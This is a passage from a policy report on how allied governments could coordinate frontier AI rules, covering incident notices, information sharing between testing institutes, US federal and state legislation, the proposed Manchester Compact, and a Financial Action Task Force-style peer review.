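*SCITUS* (2026), a compliance framework for Canada, maps 127 AI requirements in five jurisdictions and finds that many serve the same functions despite different wording. Its controls mostly cover ordinary corporate governance, such as setting up an AI committee, so it doesn't prove that duties for frontier AI match. But it suggests that allies should compare what a duty achieves before debating its wording.

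Allies can safely disagree about copyright and how far to regulate manipulation that injures nobody. California can keep its $500 million revenue threshold for requiring published frameworks and other paperwork, as long as smaller developers still have to report dangerous incidents. Illinois can require a yearly audit while the EU requires an outside evaluation. Penalties can also differ if even the lowest exceeds what a developer would save by hiding an incident.

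Tests of the models themselves should stay different on purpose, so that allies don't all miss the same danger.

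## How could allies agree on a common minimum and keep to it?

Allies need an agreement that sets a common minimum for incident notices, internal models and warnings, and a way to detect when a government ignores it. They already have several forums where they can negotiate, but all of them depend on voluntary cooperation.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it has produced | What it can't compel |
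|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Three joint testing exercises | A member to test a model or share a result |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework, run by the OECD | Any developer that volunteers | Published answers to a common questionnaire | A developer to answer, or to answer accurately |
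| Seoul commitments of 2024 | 20 companies | Safety frameworks from most of the signatories | A company to keep its promises |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | A British proposal | Anything, so far |

The network used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes that the US stayed in after President Trump took office, although his Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, which became CAISI. By November 2026 CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This matters to allies too, because if CAISSI doesn't warn them about a model, they need to know that it found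 no problem, rather than that someone in the White House wanted the finding withheld.

The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, opened a questionnaire about how developers follow it. Its first analysis of the answers covered 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD publishes the answers without checking them, but all developers get the same questions, so a Canadian official with no legal powers can at least compare what the companies say.

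The Seoul commitments are more demanding on paper. Sixteen companies, and later 20, promised to publish frameworks by February 2025 that define intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the intolerable level. METR later counted 12 companies with such policies. One unusual strength is that the signatories include Chinese developers such as Zhipu AI, which no allied country could have legally forced to sign.

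### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants G20 members to agree on the compact during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
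- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

A government could currently sign up to all four without changing any laws. AISI is due to publish more detailed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

The first guardrail also looks difficult. AISI told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). No existing test shows that a model is controllable, so the compact can't depend on one. It could depend on incident reports and outside checks instead.

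Britain presents itself as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). All seven allied governments are in the G20, but so are China, India and Russia. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs both the US and China on board. That is right if the aim is to prevent a loss of control anywhere in the world. But waiting for China to agree to a rule about who is told of an incident at OpenAI would delay the rule in order to include a country that the Americans don't want to tell.

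### What could the testing institutes tell each other?

Thurnherr's proposal for the British and American institutes is the most detailed attempt to decide what allies should share. For each kind of information, Thurnherr asks whether a leak could help somebody build more capable AI or create a security risk, and whether the information belongs to a company or is otherwise sensitive. If both answers are no, the institutes should share it with the whole network. If either is clearly yes, they should withhold it for now, or perhaps give it to one trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases one by one.

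| Tier | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute, standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of incidents | Of little use to a thief or a competitor |
| Decide case by case | Early research, forecasts of future abilities, detailed test methods, results after a model's release | Some of it could guide people who want to misuse a model |
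| Withhold from the network | Results before release, early access, model weights, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers | Leaks could help rivals or thieves, and developers might stop cooperating |

Items belong in the middle tier for different reasons. To test whether a model can help make a pathogen, researchers have to extract dangerous knowledge from it, so a full description of the test also shows others how to extract it. A forecast that the next model will be good at hacking may encourage somebody to steal it. Even safety research is hard to classify, because work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful to a competitor.

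Thurnherr says sharing can help institutes agree on what is dangerous, trust one another more and avoid duplicating work when staff are scarce. The default tier would provide some of each benefit, and allies could agree to it now. But Australia would not have learned about its Medicare portal from the information shared under that tier. Thurnherr also expects the tiers to need frequent revision.

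### Why do American choices matter so much?

Most frontier developers are American, so the US can regulate them alone, and its allies mostly can't. Chatham House concludes that the US therefore has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements. The EU has few frontier developers, and critics say it regulates without having "skin in the game". Smaller countries worry more about getting access to the models than about restraining them.

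The Trump administration has said much the same thing more bluntly. On 25 June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected efforts to create a global framework for AI and urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He spoke at an unfortunate time, while the American export order still kept foreigners from using Anthropic's best models.

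In September, Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. A few days later the White House changed course slightly. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which promises internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to review progress. Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), but nobody announced any means of enforcing it. He told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

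In December the six companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have no deadline for finishing an audit. The pledge would be more useful to allies if they could read the audit results.

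Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* reports that people who designed the British and European systems thought any US framework would be only a start. The EU wants several independent checks on a model, while the US relies mainly on standards from companies and industry. Chris Canal, whose firm EquiStamp has worked for both the EU and the UK, recommends starting with specific threats, such as biological weapons, and measuring how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do.

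The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The EU can hardly recognise American tests as equivalent to its own without seeing the rules for them.

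### Where does US federal law stand?

Congress has passed no frontier AI law, and repeated attempts there to pre-empt state AI laws, meaning to displace them with federal law, have failed. In December 2025 Trump instead issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The German Marshall Fund notes that many legal experts expected the order itself to be challenged in court, because only Congress can pre-empt state law.

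The June 2026 draft bill came from a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would freeze state laws for three years in exchange for two audits a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, twice as many as Illinois will require. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

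Then the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that the party plans to introduce many AI bills from January. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, says the result upended Republican plans for pre-emption. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks strong legislation is now much more likely, while Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but sees a chance of a federal standard and closer ties with Europe.

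Even after their midterm gains, Democrats would need Republican votes to pass federal AI legislation. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought they might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so they would need four Republicans. Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump opposes federal legislation and keeps his veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even on Hashim's numbers, that would require 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

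A deal that Trump would sign probably has to include some pre-emption of state laws. Federal laws that pre-empt state ones have usually been bipartisan and rarely take over a whole policy area, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The best time to pass them tends to be when state laws have begun to conflict but aren't yet entrenched. Frontier AI doesn't fit this pattern well, since the laws of California, New York and Illinois hardly conflict. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, thinks the window for legislation opens right after the midterms and closes with the next primaries.

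A US federal law that set minimum standards would give allies one national authority to deal with. But if the law barred states from setting stricter rules, it could remove California's reporting duties and internal-use rules, which also protect people in Australia.

### What could each side offer?

Britain has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and its last budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, cyber defences and related protection. The other entries below are guesses about a possible bargain, since no government has published one.

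| Government | Could offer | Might want |
|---|---|---|
| US | Early access to models, exemptions from export orders, warnings from CAISSI | Fewer duplicate tests for its companies |
| EU | Access to its market, recognition of American tests | Access to models and prompt incident reports |
| UK | Experienced testers and simulated networks | A guarantee against losing access |
| Japan and South Korea | Chipmaking equipment and memory chips | Reliable supplies of models and computing |
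| Canada and Australia | Electricity and sites for data centres | Incident notices and test results |

Recognition is the most promising of these because the regulator granting it gives up little. If the EU accepted an American or British institute's evaluation in place of the one its Code requires, the developer would save weeks of duplicate work. In return, the AI Office could insist on reading the full results. It shouldn't accept the new American audits, at least not yet, because an audit of a company's controls doesn't show what its model can do.

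Allies have more leverage over developers when they jointly make market access conditional on a common standard. As an invented example, suppose a developer makes $100 million in profit a year, with 2% coming from Canada and 40% from all the allies outside the US, and meeting the standard would cost it $20 million. If only Canada requires compliance, the developer would lose $2 million by leaving but save $20 million, so it would leave. If all these allies require it, leaving would lose the developer $40 million to save the same $20 million, so it would stay. Joint action is therefore a reasonable answer to the British government's fear that a law of its own would cut Britain off from new models.

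Allies could also deal with American states. The German Marshall Fund suggests that Europeans build links with officials in California and New York. The US Constitution forbids states from making treaties and restricts their other agreements with foreign governments, but looser arrangements have survived. The first Trump administration sued California in 2019 over linking its carbon market with Quebec's, and a federal judge ruled for California in 2020. If California were to send incident reports routinely to Brussels or Canberra, it would probably want to amend SB 53 to allow this explicitly.

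### Treaties, equivalence and conditional access

A treaty would bind governments most firmly, but the US Senate must approve one by a two-thirds vote, and a president can later withdraw from it. The US withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, although the Senate had approved it in 1993. The closest existing treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which the EU, the UK and the US signed in 2024. It lets each government choose how to deal with private companies, which develop all the frontier models.

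Equivalence needs no treaty, but the EU and the US still took 31 months to reach a deal on clearing houses. Either side can also withdraw recognition for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during an argument about a much wider agreement, even though the exchanges hadn't become any riskier.

With conditional access, a government lets a developer sell in its market, or to its public services, only if the developer meets the standard. The condition applies directly to companies and doesn't need Washington's consent. But the US might retaliate with tariffs or export controls, and a condition on sales doesn't cover a model that its developer never sells. Applying the condition only to sales to public buyers would be a cautious first step, because an ordinary procurement rule could do it.

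### The Financial Action Task Force

Peer review is the remaining option, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has practised it for decades. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty and can't fine anyone, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed themselves to its standards. A review runs roughly like this:

1. The country sends in its laws and answers questions about them.
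2. Experts from other governments grade the laws against 40 recommendations, from "compliant" to "non-compliant".
3. The experts visit for about two weeks, interview officials and banks, and grade 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors actually convict money launderers.
4. FATF's members debate the report and publish it with all the grades.
5. A country with poor grades normally gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't, FATF may put it on the "grey list", with an action plan and deadlines.

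The whole review takes more than a year. A country leaves the grey list when another visit confirms that it has carried out the plan. The much shorter "black list" has included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF asks all countries to apply extra checks or stronger measures to those on it.

Listing harms a country's economy because banks consult the list. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an IMF working paper on 89 emerging and developing countries, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, or about $30 billion for an economy of $400 billion. Such estimates are uncertain because countries with weak controls often have other problems that deter investors, and Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) found no general effect on cross-border bank flows. The evidence that governments respond to listing is stronger. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement,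 and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing prompted countries to pass laws against terrorist financing, and attributed this to pressure from banks and investors.

Passing laws is easier than making them work. FATF's own 2022 stocktaking found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that their results lagged well behind. Countries could do well in FATF's earlier reviews with good laws that nobody enforced, so after 2013 it began to grade outcomes systematically.

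*Global Shell Games* (2014) shows how far practice can fall short of an agreed standard. Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies, asking for a company with a hidden owner. FATF's standards require such owners to be identifiable, but nearly half of the firms that replied didn't ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy pressure to comply, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, and American firms were among the worst.

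FATF has also been more lenient with its most powerful member. It grey-listed Iceland in 2019 and Malta in 2021, but never the United States, which it had rated "non-compliant" on company ownership in 2016. In March 2024 FATF raised that rating to "largely compliant" after Congress required companies to report their owners. A year later the Treasury exempted companies formed in the US. A country can therefore keep a good rating for a new law after it stops enforcing that law.

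### Would published ratings work for AI?

An AI version could copy the reviews easily enough, because it would cover only seven governments and its standard would be much shorter than 40 recommendations. From the start, reviewers should grade what authorities do. For example, they could publish the results of emergency drills, including how many hours it took to alert every ally.

The punishment is harder to copy. In AI, no institution does what banks do and charges a country more for weak supervision, and a poor grade for the US wouldn't stop anybody from buying American models. Allies could create a penalty by refusing to recognize tests from a government whose institute scored badly. They shouldn't withhold warnings from that government as punishment, because its hospitals would be just as exposed to an attack.

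The rating itself might still embarrass a government, particularly a British one that wants to lead on AI safety. It would probably embarrass the present US administration less.

### Which route is fastest, and which would last?

| Route | Possible start | If a new US government loses interest |
|---|---|---|
| Notices between institutes | Weeks | The US can stop at once |
| Peer review | One to two years | The other allies can continue |
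| Conditional access | Months for public buyers, longer for a statute | Allies' own rules remain |
| Equivalence | Two to three years | Either side can withdraw |
| Treaty | Several years | The US stays bound until a president leaves |

These times are rough estimates based on the precedents. FATF published its first list of uncooperative countries in 2000, eleven years after it was founded, and none of the 15 listed was a member.

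Notices between institutes are the fastest route because officials can start with a memorandum and a list of phone numbers. Developers' confidential information would still need legal protection, and an institute can pass on only what it knows. But a short notice without technical details avoids most of Thurnherr's objections.

Such an informal arrangement might also last longer than expected. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but he kept Biden's testing institute and renamed it CAISI. Britain's institute also survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024. Governments seem to find technical experts useful whatever they think of the previous government's policy. But an institute could survive and still lose its independence, which is why the reports about CAISI are worrying.

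National statutes are the safest way to impose obligations on developers. Legislatures can repeal them, but that takes a public vote and usually a long process. If Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia each put the same reporting duty into law, a change of government in Washington wouldn't end it, and each country could enforce it against any developer with assets or customers there. Peer review would then show which countries had stopped enforcing it.

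Chatham House suspects that serious cooperation may come only after a crisis, when governments would lose more by doing nothing than by coordinating. If so, allies should draft the text of an incident notice and a model statute now, since a government in an emergency will adopt whatever text is ready.
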